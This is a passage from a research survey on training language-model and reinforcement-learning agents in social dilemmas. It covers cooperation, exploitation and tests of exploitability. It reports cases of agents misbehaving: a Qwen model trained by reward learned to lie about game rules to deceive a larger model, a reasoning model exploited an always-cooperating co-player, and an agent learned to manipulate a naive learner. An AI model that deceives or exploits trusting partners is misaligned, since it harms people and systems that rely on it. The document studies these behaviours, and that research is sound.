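Almost all of this evidence comes from two-player encounters in which each player knows exactly what the other did, and extortion depends on both conditions. In the worked example, the extorter has to respond to each move of one particular co-player. The margin is small, because the co-player would stop gaining by cooperating if the extorter returned cooperation 33 per cent of the time instead of 60. In Harvest, an agent cannot direct its retaliation at a single defector.

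Unlike in the matrix games, cooperating in CleanUp-lite takes a sequence of actions, but the game still has only two players, and both see the whole grid. The tournament that included DUOS added the Coin Game, which also has two players. Wolfe and Plotkin studied large populations, but their agents met in pairs, knew their exact gradients and responded only to the co-player's last move.

Weis and colleagues argue that their approach should extend to large sequence models, which already learn in context and train on varied data. Their agents were recurrent networks with 128 hidden units playing one matrix game. Unlike those agents, language models begin training with habits learned from human text, which includes many descriptions of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

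## Training language models in social dilemmas

A language model may tend to cooperate even before it is trained on a game, because it has learned from human text and its developers have usually trained it further to be helpful. A small network with random starting weights has no such tendency. Some researchers only prompt a language model to play, leaving its weights fixed, while others train it on the rewards it earns in the game. Only training experiments can show whether the tendency to cooperate survives when the model learns to maximize its own reward.

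### How prompted models play

According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, both from 2023 or earlier, cooperated more than people do in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and seldom retaliated when their co-player defected only occasionally. GPT-4, by contrast, defected for the rest of the game after its co-player defected once.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent language models, large and small, with and without explicit reasoning. All six defected throughout in four single-round dilemmas.

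In repeated games, the wording and length of the prompt can affect how often a model cooperates. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, cooperated 99 per cent of the time when it saw one past round and 25 per cent when it saw 80. Google's Gemma-3-12B cooperated about 100 per cent of the time however many rounds it saw. A model's reasoning can also lead it to exploit a co-player. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) follows a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model in a game against a co-player that always cooperated. Once the model had concluded in its written reasoning that the co-player would always cooperate, its probability of defecting rose sharply. This is a single game, so it does not show how common the behaviour is.

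### Three games for language models

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (November 2025), Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained models in three two-player games of ten rounds each.

The simplest game is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Descriptions of this game are probably in the models' pretraining data, so the prompt omits its name and labels the moves A and B.

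In Split No-Comm, the players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 points apiece to a player, and both players can see all the values. The values always conflict, but they add up to the same total for both players. So in every round one kind is worth more to the first player, another is worth more to the second, and the remaining kind is worth the same to both. The players state their claims at the same time, and for each kind of item a player receives

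10 × own claim / max(10, sum of both claims)

If the players' claims total ten items or fewer, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise, each gets a share of the ten items in proportion to its claim.

Trust-and-Split has only ten coins to divide, but it adds private information and conversation. Each player receives a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both make their claims. The game reveals hands and claims before the next round, so a player can lie about its hand, but its co-player will find out.

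Cooperating in either splitting game means leaving items to the player who values them more. Defecting means claiming everything. The average payoffs per round follow from the splitting rule, if cooperators in Trust-and-Split know who has the winning hand:

| | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Defect against a cooperator (T) | 141.7 | 52.5 |
| Both cooperate (R) | 127.5 | 50 |
| Both defect (P) | 82.5 | 27.5 |
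| Cooperate with a defector (S) | 68.3 | 25 |

Both games are Prisoner's Dilemmas, though the temptation to defect is small. In Trust-and-Split, a player with the losing hand who claims all the coins gains 5 points, and its co-player loses 50.

### Multi-agent GRPO and the drift to greed

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a policy gradient method that developers commonly use to train language models. It judges an answer by comparing its reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. This is expensive in a long game, because every turn has a different prompt and would need its own set of alternative answers. Piche and colleagues instead play K complete games from the same random seed, so that the hands and item values are identical, and compare the games turn by turn:

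advantage = G − average of G in the other K − 1 games

Here G is the player's discounted reward from that turn onwards. If four games return 40, 30, 30 and 20, the advantage is 13.3 in the best game and −13.3 in the worst. Training makes everything the model wrote in that turn more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

In multi-agent GRPO, each player applies this update using only its own reward, so it is an independent learner. Both players come from the same model, which makes this self-play. Piche and colleagues kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of added weights.

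The experiments used models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. Models from every family ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all the models started above the payoff for mutual defection and then drifted down to it. In the splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before becoming greedy themselves. The Llama and Gemma models cooperated little in those games even at the start, when their rewards were low, and they moved straight to greedy play.

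In Split No-Comm, the trained agents made the highest possible claim for every item, including items their co-player valued more. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other their hands honestly and then claimed every coin. They probably stayed honest because no message can change the split once both players claim everything, so lying brings no extra reward.

Pairs of greedy agents in Trust-and-Split earned 27.5 points each. Piche and colleagues also trained cooperators on the sum of both players' rewards, and pairs of these earned 49.9 each. But when a cooperator played a defector, the cooperator earned 17.5 and the defector earned 50.6. A cooperator would have earned 25 by claiming all the coins whenever it held the winning hand, so these agents must sometimes have claimed too little.

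The fixed length of the games does not seem to explain the greed. A player that knows which round is last has no reason to cooperate in it, but Piche and colleagues found no difference when they made the length random.

Other training experiments have had similar results. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Segura, Hailes and Musolesi trained pairs of Gemma-2-2b models as independent learners with another policy gradient method, PPO, and every pair ended in mutual defection. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained the same model with its own payoff as the reward, and it learned to defect even against tit-for-tat.

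That result is surprising because, with the running payoffs used in this experiment, a patient agent does better by cooperating with tit-for-tat. The training software probably explains it. Segura and colleagues had to write their own version of PPO because the standard version in the same software library treats each answer as a complete episode. An agent trained that way never receives credit for what happens in the next round, so its discount factor is in effect zero and retaliation cannot deter it. Piche and colleagues' agents turned greedy even though later rounds counted, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.96.

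### Exploiting a frozen language model

Besides self-play, in which both players learn, Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in Trust-and-Split against a much larger co-player that could not learn, GPT-OSS-120B. The Qwen agent did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to gain at the larger model's expense, and the gap kept widening.

Some of the gain came from the Qwen agent lying about the rules. Suppose GPT-OSS-120B holds rock and the Qwen agent holds scissors, and each knows the other's hand. Rock beats scissors, so the coins are worth more to GPT-OSS-120B. The Qwen agent states that scissors beat rock, that it therefore values the coins more, and that its co-player should claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such statements. In one recorded exchange, its reasoning covered the arithmetic but not whether its co-player might be deceiving it.

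The agents that learned through self-play had been honest about their hands. Here a lie could change the co-player's claim, so training rewarded it.

A Qwen agent trained against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, learned the same strategy and began to outscore it after roughly 150 steps. This experiment was run only once because paid access to the model made repeats expensive. Both frozen models date from 2025 and ran at their low reasoning setting, so the experiments don't show how stronger models, or the same models with more reasoning, would respond.

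### How Advantage Alignment produces reciprocity

LOLA could in principle teach a language model to reciprocate, but its cost grows with the square of the number of parameters. Piche and colleagues adapted a cheaper method called Advantage Alignment, which three of them had earlier helped to develop for small networks. Let A be the agent's advantages and B its co-player's. Where multi-agent GRPO reinforces turn t in proportion to Aₜ, Advantage Alignment uses

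Aₜ + βγ × Bₜ × M, with M = γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …

Each part has a simple meaning:

- Aₜ is the agent's own gain from the turn, as in GRPO.
- Bₜ is positive if the turn went better than usual for the co-player and negative if it went worse.
- M is the agent's record so far. It is positive if the agent has been doing well, and recent rounds count most.
- β sets the strength of the added term. At β = 0 the method is multi-agent GRPO again.

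Because the update multiplies Bₜ by M, the agent's record decides whether training favours helping or hurting the co-player:

| | Moves that help the co-player | Moves that hurt the co-player |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has been doing well | become more likely | become less likely |
| The agent has been doing badly | become less likely | become more likely |

In the running example, cooperating costs the agent 1 and gives its co-player 3. If we treat these amounts as the advantages, cooperation receives a credit of

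3βγM − 1

With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the credit is 1.7 when M = 1 and −3.7 when M = −1. Training therefore strengthens cooperation after good treatment and weakens it after bad treatment. The expression has the same form as 3γk − 1, the value of one extra cooperation in a repeated game, but the agent's own record replaces k, the co-player's responsiveness.

The derivation assumes that a co-player tends to choose the actions that are most valuable to it. If an agent returns good treatment, treating that agent well becomes more valuable to the co-player, so the co-player does it more often.

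β, the strength of the added term, has to be chosen carefully. If it is too small, the agents turn greedy. If it is too large, they can increase the added term by making their own advantages negative, since the product of two negative numbers is positive. Piche and colleagues chose a different β for each game, from 0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma to 2 in Trust-and-Split. Training also requires access to every player's rewards, which separate companies might not share. Once trained, an agent needs only its own observations.

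### What the trained agents did

Piche and colleagues trained eight agents per game, each from a different random seed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents cooperated with one another and with unconditional cooperators. Against a permanent defector they lost the first round and then defected. The average payoffs in the other games were:

| Co-player | Split No-Comm: agent | Split No-Comm: co-player | Trust-and-Split: agent | Trust-and-Split: co-player |
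|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another such agent | 109.8 | 109.8 | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Cooperator | 134 | 102.7 | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Defector | 82.0 | 86.5 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The agents lost little to defectors, since two defectors in Split No-Comm earn 82.5 each. They took advantage of cooperators, and in Split No-Comm this was exploitation in the strict sense, because they earned 134, more than the 127.5 they would have earned from mutual cooperation.

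These averages include failed runs, since two of the eight agents in each splitting game played greedily. If those two earned what an ordinary defector earns, the other six averaged about 131 against cooperators in Split No-Comm, while the cooperators averaged about 114. Under the same assumption, both sides averaged about 43 in Trust-and-Split. So the successful agents exploited cooperators in Split No-Comm, but the whole gap in Trust-and-Split may come from the two failed runs.

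Piche and colleagues then froze these agents and trained ordinary GRPO learners against them in Trust-and-Split. The learners could not gain an advantage over the frozen agents and learned to cooperate. An ordinary GRPO learner can therefore learn that cooperation is beneficial when its partner already reciprocates and later rounds count.

Instructing a model worked less well than training it. When Piche and colleagues told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat, it roughly did so in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it did not cooperate reliably in the splitting games.

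### Which parts mattered, and where the method failed

The full method also uses the group comparison from multi-agent GRPO and a buffer of earlier versions of the agent, which serve as co-players in half of the training games. Piche and colleagues removed each part in turn and trained three agents per version. The table shows the agents' average reward per round in self-play.

| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
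|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without past selves | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without the group comparison | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the alignment term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Only the alignment term was necessary in every game. Playing against past versions of themselves was needed in Split No-Comm, where agents that played only against their current version became greedy. The group comparison mattered most in Trust-and-Split, where hidden hands and free conversation make rewards noisy.

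Without the alignment term, agents defected even though they still played against past versions of themselves. This limits the idea that varied partners produce cooperation. Weis and colleagues got agents to cooperate by having them play half their games against randomly drawn strategies. Agents here also played half their games against past selves, but those all came from a single model that was becoming greedier, so they probably offered much less variety. Nobody has yet reported whether playing against random strategies would also lead language models to cooperate.

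Two of the eight agents were greedy, and they may have failed for technical reasons. In the runs that did badly, the probabilities the software computed during play stopped matching those from training, which corrupted the updates. The agents' language then drifted, and they often broke the required answer format.

The method also failed to transfer to another model family. Piche and colleagues used it to train Olmo3 7B in Trust-and-Split, with the settings they had chosen for Qwen. After about 400 steps the model's output became increasingly random, and all three runs ended in malformed text. Different settings might have worked, but so far the method has succeeded only with Qwen-2.5 models.

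### A language model that shapes its co-player

Unlike Advantage Alignment, which is designed to produce agents that resist exploitation, ShapeLLM, the method in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trains the shaper only to maximize its own reward. The shaper and a naive learner play five episodes of 20 rounds. The learner updates after each episode, while the shaper updates only after all five. The shaper's prompt shows the last round and a running count of how often each combination of moves has occurred, so the shaper can tell how its co-player is changing.

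In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper earned 3.96 points per round and the learner 0.10, though the learner could have earned at least 1 by always defecting. The shaper began by cooperating often, cut back sharply, held steady long enough to keep the learner cooperating, and then slowly stopped cooperating altogether. It did just as well against learners that initially cooperated only a quarter of the time. Segura and colleagues also gave an ordinary learner a similar summary of past play, but that alone did not produce this result.

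In Chicken, the shaper earned 2.98 and its co-player earned 1.01, while two naive learners averaged 2 each. But in Stag Hunt, the shaper helped both players. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners converged to the worse equilibrium, and the average payoff was 1.30. With a shaper, both players earned 3.96.

All of these experiments used one model with 2 billion parameters, which answered with a single token and no written reasoning. They show that a language model can learn to shape a learner like itself, but not that it could do so through conversation or against a larger model.

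### Training on moral rewards

Changing the reward is another way to stop a model from learning to defect. Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2b with rewards like those in their 2024 experiments with small networks. Each prompt contained the payoffs and the moves from the previous round, and the model chose between moves labelled action1 and action2. It trained for 1,000 episodes against either tit-for-tat or a second learning model.

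With a utilitarian reward, the sum of both players' payoffs, the model learned to cooperate. It cooperated regardless of its co-player's previous move, and it cooperated even in another game where defecting would have produced a higher total. An agent that values its co-player's payoff as much as its own has no reason to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

With a rule-following reward, the model lost 3 points for defecting against a co-player that had just cooperated, and it learned to almost never do so. It came to cooperate in general during training, but in later tests with new labels for the moves, it mostly defected after its co-player defected. This is closer to tit-for-tat than to the near-unconditional cooperation of the small networks in 2024. The reward is the same whether or not the model retaliates, so the retaliation must come from something else and might not be stable. *When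 Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes earlier findings that moral constraints can make language models easier for selfish agents to exploit.

Tennant and colleagues also trained a model on its own payoff for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. The model lost part of its selfish strategy during training, and in later tests it behaved much like models trained only on the moral reward.

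The trained behaviour carried over to four other matrix games, especially for the rule-following model. But behaviour changed when Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of action1 and action2, so the models had partly learned the labels themselves. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games were too similar to the training game to show that the models had learned a general principle.

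*Pedagogical Games* sets a harder test by training models only on numerical games with no moral language. This training reduced harmful actions by up to 35 per cent in environments with unrelated content. The improvement appeared after training on repeated public goods games, but not after training on two-player reciprocity games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and only when the games' complexity suited the model's ability.

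A designer can also train a model without rewards. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculated the best moves for a self-interested player and for a moral one, then trained GPT-4o to imitate those moves.

### Populations of strategies written by language models

A population can become more selfish even if no model's weights change, because users may copy whichever assistant earns the most. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* with two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They prompted each model to describe aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in ordinary language, and GPT-4o turned both models' strategies into programs. Populations of 12 players then went through a Moran process, in which players with high scores are more likely to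 be copied and each copy replaces a random player, until all 12 have the same attitude.

When populations started with equal numbers of each type, aggressive players took over in 4 to 19 per cent of runs, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. Most cooperative strategies resembled tit-for-tat, so aggressive players gained little from them.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. From an equal start, cooperation was the most common outcome in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt, and neutral strategies were the most common in the other two. Cooperation lost this advantage when eight of the twelve players began as aggressive and one move in ten went wrong. Aggression then took over in 52 to 77 per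 cent of runs, compared with the 67 per cent expected by chance. Errors set off retaliation between reciprocators and also make a deliberate defection look like an accident.

Cooperation is even harder to sustain in large groups, because players cannot single out a defector for retaliation. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write "collective" and "selfish" strategies for three group games. Players saw only how many others had cooperated in the last round.

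When the researchers fixed the mixture of selfish and collective strategies, the effect of the selfish ones depended on the model. In the public goods game, the total payoff of Claude's and GPT's groups collapsed once the share of collective strategies fell to about 40 per cent. Gemini's groups did fairly well even when every strategy was selfish, because its selfish strategies contributed more often. In a game with a shared resource, though, groups of 64 collective Gemini strategies reached only half of the possible welfare.

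The researchers then let 512 simulated users copy one another's choice of model and attitude for 2,000 generations. Welfare in the table ranges from 0 per cent, the lowest possible total payoff, to 100 per cent, the highest.

| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
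| Avoiding a disaster if half contribute | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to chance, because some groups of four contain only collective strategies, and their high payoffs attract imitators. Incentives also differ with group size. In the public goods game, each contribution is doubled and split equally among the group, so a player who contributes loses a net 0.5 points in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64.

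Rules that let players commit to cooperation can make selection increase cooperation rather than reduce it. Tewolde and colleagues gave prompted models several such options, including contracts that specify payments for particular moves and a mediator that chooses moves for players who delegate to it. Contracts and mediators worked best, while cooperation from repeated play weakened sharply when co-players varied. When the researchers let the more successful models spread through the population, cooperation under these arrangements increased.

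## Testing whether trained agents can be exploited

Agents that cooperate with the partners they trained with may fail with others. A group of unconditional cooperators earns as much as a group of reciprocators until a defector joins. To find such weaknesses, researchers freeze the trained agents and pair them with co-players that behave differently.

### What a good agent should do

In work first released in 2017, Lerer and Peysakhovich said an agent in a social dilemma should cooperate with cooperators, avoid exploitation by defectors, and give everyone else a reason to cooperate. An agent that always defects avoids exploitation but gives nobody a reason to cooperate. An extorter avoids exploitation and gives its co-player a reason to cooperate, but two extorters defect against each other. Tit-for-tat comes close to meeting all three requirements in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Lerer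 and Peysakhovich wanted agents that could do the same in games where no move is labeled "defect".

The agent has two trained policies, a cooperative one that maximises the players' combined reward and a selfish one. It starts with the cooperative policy. After each of its co-player's actions, it estimates how much more the co-player gained than cooperating would have earned, and adds this to a running total. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for long enough to cancel the gain, then goes back to cooperating. With the payoffs in the running example, defecting against a cooperator gains 1 point. One round of retaliation reduces the defector's payoff by at least 2 points in the next round, or 1.8 after discounting at 0.9, so a single round is enough.

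This method requires the agent to see what its co-player does and to judge what each action was worth. In 2018 the same two researchers proposed an alternative that uses only the agent's own past rewards. The agent sets a threshold between the rewards it would expect with a cooperator and with a defector. It cooperates while its average reward is above the threshold and defects while the average is below it.

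The reward-based agent can work when much of the game is hidden from it, but it may mistake bad luck for defection. Its threshold also allows some exploitation. With the running payoffs and a threshold of 2.5, a co-player can defect in nearly one round in six without provoking retaliation, and earn about 3.17 per round instead of 3.

### A payoff table against fixed partners

The simplest test pairs the frozen agent in turn with a copy of itself, a permanent cooperator, and a permanent defector. The table gives average payoffs per round in the running example, with a discount factor of 0.9. The extorter is the one described earlier, and it opens with a defection. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row.

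| Agent | Earns with a copy of itself | Earns against a permanent defector | Co-player earns by always cooperating | Co-player earns by always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Always-defect | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Extorter | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 0.9 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 3 | 0.8 | 3 | 1.6 |

An agent is safe if it earns about 1 against a permanent defector, since two defectors earn 1 each. It gives its co-player a reason to cooperate if the co-player earns more by cooperating than by defecting. Tit-for-two-tats does almost as well as tit-for-tat on these measures, but a co-player that defects every other round never triggers retaliation and earns 3.53 per round. The table doesn't show this because neither fixed partner alternates between cooperating and defecting.

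### Training an exploiter

A researcher can find weaknesses of this kind without guessing them in advance by freezing the trained agent and training a new agent to earn as much reward as possible against it. Because the frozen agent no longer learns, the new agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem.

Always-cooperate and tit-for-tat both earn 3 in self-play, so their average reward cannot tell them apart. An exploiter can. Against always-cooperate, it earns 4 per round by defecting every time. Tit-for-tat's next move depends only on the exploiter's last one, so the exploiter has just three patterns to compare. At a discount factor of 0.9, it earns 3 by always cooperating, 2.1 by alternating and 1.3 by always defecting. No strategy earns more than 3. (If the game has a known last round, the exploiter can defect there safely. In a ten-round game without discounting, this raises its average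 to 3.1.)

An exploiter that earns more than 3 has exploited the frozen agent in the strict sense. The frozen agent's payoff matters too, because an extorter can leave that agent with a low payoff without earning more than 3 itself. When Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had learned to find the best reply to each fixed strategy, a new agent learned to extort it. A payoff table made from those fixed strategies would have shown the frozen agent performing at its best. An exploiter also revealed that GPT-OSS-120B readily accepted false claims about the rules.

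An exploiter may fail because the agent is robust or because the exploiter learned badly. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) makes this point about Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The trained exploiters earned about 1.0 per round against an early version of Solly and about 0.25 against later ones. Both numbers are lower bounds on Solly's exploitability, because a better exploiter might have earned more. Training the same exploiter against always-cooperate is a useful check. If it does not reach 4 there, its failure against another agent is only weak evidence that the agent is robust.

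*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent test with the running payoffs. Its agent doesn't need to see its co-player's rewards, because it estimates the co-player's interests by swapping the two players' places in its own value estimates. Suppose the co-player cooperates. If the agent also cooperates, both get 3. If it defects, it gets 4 and its co-player gets 0. An agent that adds the two numbers prefers to cooperate (6 against 4) and learns a cooperative policy, while one that subtracts the co-player's number prefers to defect (4 against 0) and learns a hostile policy.

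Morri and colleagues first tested the cooperative policy alone against a selfish learner that used PPO. The learner earned 3.7 per round and the cooperative agent 0.7, less than it would have earned from mutual defection. They then let the agent switch policies, much as Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent does. It adds up how far its co-player's actions fall short of what a cooperator would have done, and switches to a hostile policy for a fixed number of steps when the total gets too high. When the learner played against a frozen agent of this kind, the two together earned 5.99 out of a possible 6, while two PPO learners together earned 2. Since only mutual cooperation yields 6, the learner must have cooperated almost all the time and found no strategy that earned it more.

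Retaliation was less useful in CleanUp-lite, the two-player cleaning game. Paired with a PPO learner, the switching agent reached a joint score of 16 and the purely cooperative agent 18, compared with 14 for two PPO learners. These differences are small relative to the variation between the five runs. A player frozen by the beam cannot clean, so retaliation also delays the next apples.

### Changing the share of defectors

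An agent that resists exploitation by one defector may still be exploited in a population full of them. The next test therefore keeps the agents frozen and varies the share of defectors from zero to nearly 100%.

In the running example, tit-for-tat players earn 1.95 and defectors earn 1.15 when each group makes up half of the population. When tit-for-tat players are only 5% of the population, just below the threshold worked out earlier, they earn 1.005 and defectors earn 1.015, so a test run only at equal shares would not show that defectors can do better.

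In games with a shared resource, the group's total reward needs its own curve, because a few defectors can ruin the outcome for everyone. One defector was enough in the open Harvest layout in SocialJax. The results can look like a Schelling diagram, which shows whether the game is a dilemma, but the sweep measures how long particular agents withstand defectors.

### Melting Pot and unfamiliar populations

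Designers often train agents with the co-players in these tests in mind. Melting Pot, a test suite introduced in 2021, instead supplies co-players the agents have never met. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which describes an extended version, warns that apparent progress may otherwise come from agents adapting ever more closely to one another. The suite now has more than 50 games and 250 test scenarios.

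A scenario combines a game with a background population of trained agents. The designer can train a focal population in the game for as long as necessary, but not against the background population. No agent learns during the test. Focal agents are the majority in "resident" scenarios and the minority in "visitor" scenarios. In a third kind of scenario, every player is a copy of one focal policy. An agent that always leaves the cleaning to others would do badly there, because nobody would clean.

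*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* explains the need for both mixtures with the example of a self-driving car maker, which cannot know whether its cars will be a small minority or most of the cars on the road. The score is the average reward of the focal agents. The test draws each focal agent independently from the population, so a group cannot rely on having exactly two cleaners and five pickers.

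In the 2021 experiments, agents trained to maximise the group's reward were often less robust with unfamiliar co-players than agents trained on their own reward. This is probably because agents that share one reward never train with a co-player that gains by exploiting them.

### The 2023 contest

The 2023 Melting Pot contest, described in *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), attracted more than 600 participants and used four games: Cleanup; an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma on a map; a berry-planting game; and a game about claiming territory. Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these included unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors, and agents that cooperate until a co-player has defected one, two or three times and then defect for good. The organisers ranked 23 teams on 51 hidden scenarios, running 80 episodes for each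 entry. Eight teams beat the best earlier baseline.

The winner wrote a separate set of rules for each game instead of training its agents. *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes these rules. In Cleanup, the agents lined up along one wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the rest only picked apples. The cleaners also switched to picking when they saw enough others in the river. In the territory game, the agents opened with a fixed routine of turns and shots. They treated any neighbour that did not perform the routine as a stranger and attacked it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they preferred to collect the resources that stand for defection.

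Learning-based teams had similar aims. One team said its ideal strategy for the Prisoner's Dilemma was to cooperate with its own agents and defect against all others. It could not find a way to distinguish the two groups using the images, so it trained its agents to cooperate with everyone.

These entries generalised in that their scores held up on hidden scenarios, but Trivedi and colleagues found that those scenarios were more like the public ones than they had intended. The top two teams excelled in some games and did very poorly in others. The background agents often did badly alongside high-scoring teams, especially teams that used hand-written rules. In one territory scenario, two focal agents removed the only background agent and divided the map between themselves. In a Cleanup scenario where the background agents would clean once a focal agent had started, the focal agents got them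 to begin and then left to eat apples.

The score rewarded this behaviour because it counted only what the focal agents earned. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* had already suggested measuring the background agents' rewards as well. Trivedi and colleagues recommend using several measures of welfare in future contests.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the entries to see which social abilities their scores reflected. They estimated how likely each entry was to have each ability, using labels that mark whether a scenario calls for reciprocity, forgiveness or other abilities. High-scoring entries did particularly well in scenarios that called for none of these abilities. Some lower-scoring entries appeared better at reciprocating and following conventions. The labels limit what the analysis can establish. For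 example, "partner choice", "time pressure" and "ostracism" apply to exactly the same scenarios, so no statistical method could separate them.

A follow-up contest in 2024 tested language-model agents in situations described in text. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports that the agents fell well short of cooperating reliably in unfamiliar situations, especially when they had to persuade others or enforce norms.

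### Repeating the training

Eighty episodes give a good estimate of how one trained agent performs, but they do not show whether the same method would produce a similar agent again. To find out, researchers have to repeat the training from different random seeds and test each agent.

Averaging over training runs can obscure how many agents are exploitable. Suppose that eight of ten runs produce tit-for-tat and two produce always-cooperate. Exploiters would earn 3.2 on average, and a reader could conclude that all ten agents are slightly exploitable, although eight are safe and two are defenceless. Reporting the results of each run, or at least the worst one, would make this clear. The two greedy agents among the eight trained with Advantage Alignment distorted the averages in the same way.

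The researcher should train the exploiter with several random seeds too, but the best result matters more than the average because each exploiter gives a lower bound on what an opponent could gain. One success is enough to establish a weakness. The researcher should then measure the best exploiter again in new episodes, in case its score was due to luck.

### A test that gives false comfort

An agent can pass a test of resistance to defectors without being cooperative. In *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) trained agents with an added "status-quo loss". At each step, an agent simulates both players repeating their last moves for up to ten more rounds, and learns from the simulated rewards as well as the real ones. For an exploited agent, the simulated exploitation continues, so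 it quickly defects in return. Exploitation then stops being worthwhile, and the agents' remaining choice is between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

In self-play, agents trained with the method came close to full cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with almost no variation over 20 runs, and took almost only coins of their own colour in the Coin Game. Ordinary selfish learners defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

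Badjatiya and colleagues then trained one of these agents in the Coin Game with a partner that always defected. It learned to defect, which they present as resistance to exploitation. They also trained one with a partner that always cooperated, and it learned to defect too. They count this as a strength because the agent can both resist exploitation and exploit others.

Only the test with the cooperator shows that the agent's restraint depends on its partner's ability to retaliate. The test with the defector reveals little, because an ordinary selfish learner would have passed it too.

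The agents in both tests were still learning and had time to adapt, so the results describe the learning method. They do not show how an agent that had finished training in self-play would play its first game against an unfamiliar player, which a user of the agent would need to know.

### Is it a failure to exploit an unconditional cooperator?

Defecting is the best reply to an unconditional cooperator, so an agent that defects against one is only doing what its training rewards. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* assumes that rational agents will exploit such a partner and aims to make agents less vulnerable. The fixed cooperator in a test is also only a script, so defection does not harm it.

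Exploiting unconditional cooperators can support cooperation in a population, because it keeps them from becoming so common that defectors can spread. Win-stay lose-shift has this effect. If it defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator, the two moves differ, so it keeps defecting until another accident. A test that fails every agent that exploits cooperators would also fail this strategy, which is one of the most stable ways for two learners to cooperate.

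However, exploitation reduces the pair's joint payoff, from 6 to 4 in the running example. Trivedi and colleagues define cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, so exploitation does not qualify. They also suggest that harm to background agents could indicate how trained agents would affect people. Outside a test, a co-player that keeps cooperating may be a person who trusts the agent or a system that cannot retaliate.

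The disagreement is partly about what the test is for. Exploiting a cooperator counts against the claim that an agent is cooperative, because cooperating with cooperators was the first of Lerer and Peysakhovich's requirements, but it doesn't count against a claim only that the agent can protect itself. An agent can meet that requirement without becoming vulnerable. Tit-for-tat earns 3 points per round against an unconditional cooperator when it could earn 4 by defecting, and still loses only 0.1 per round to a permanent defector.
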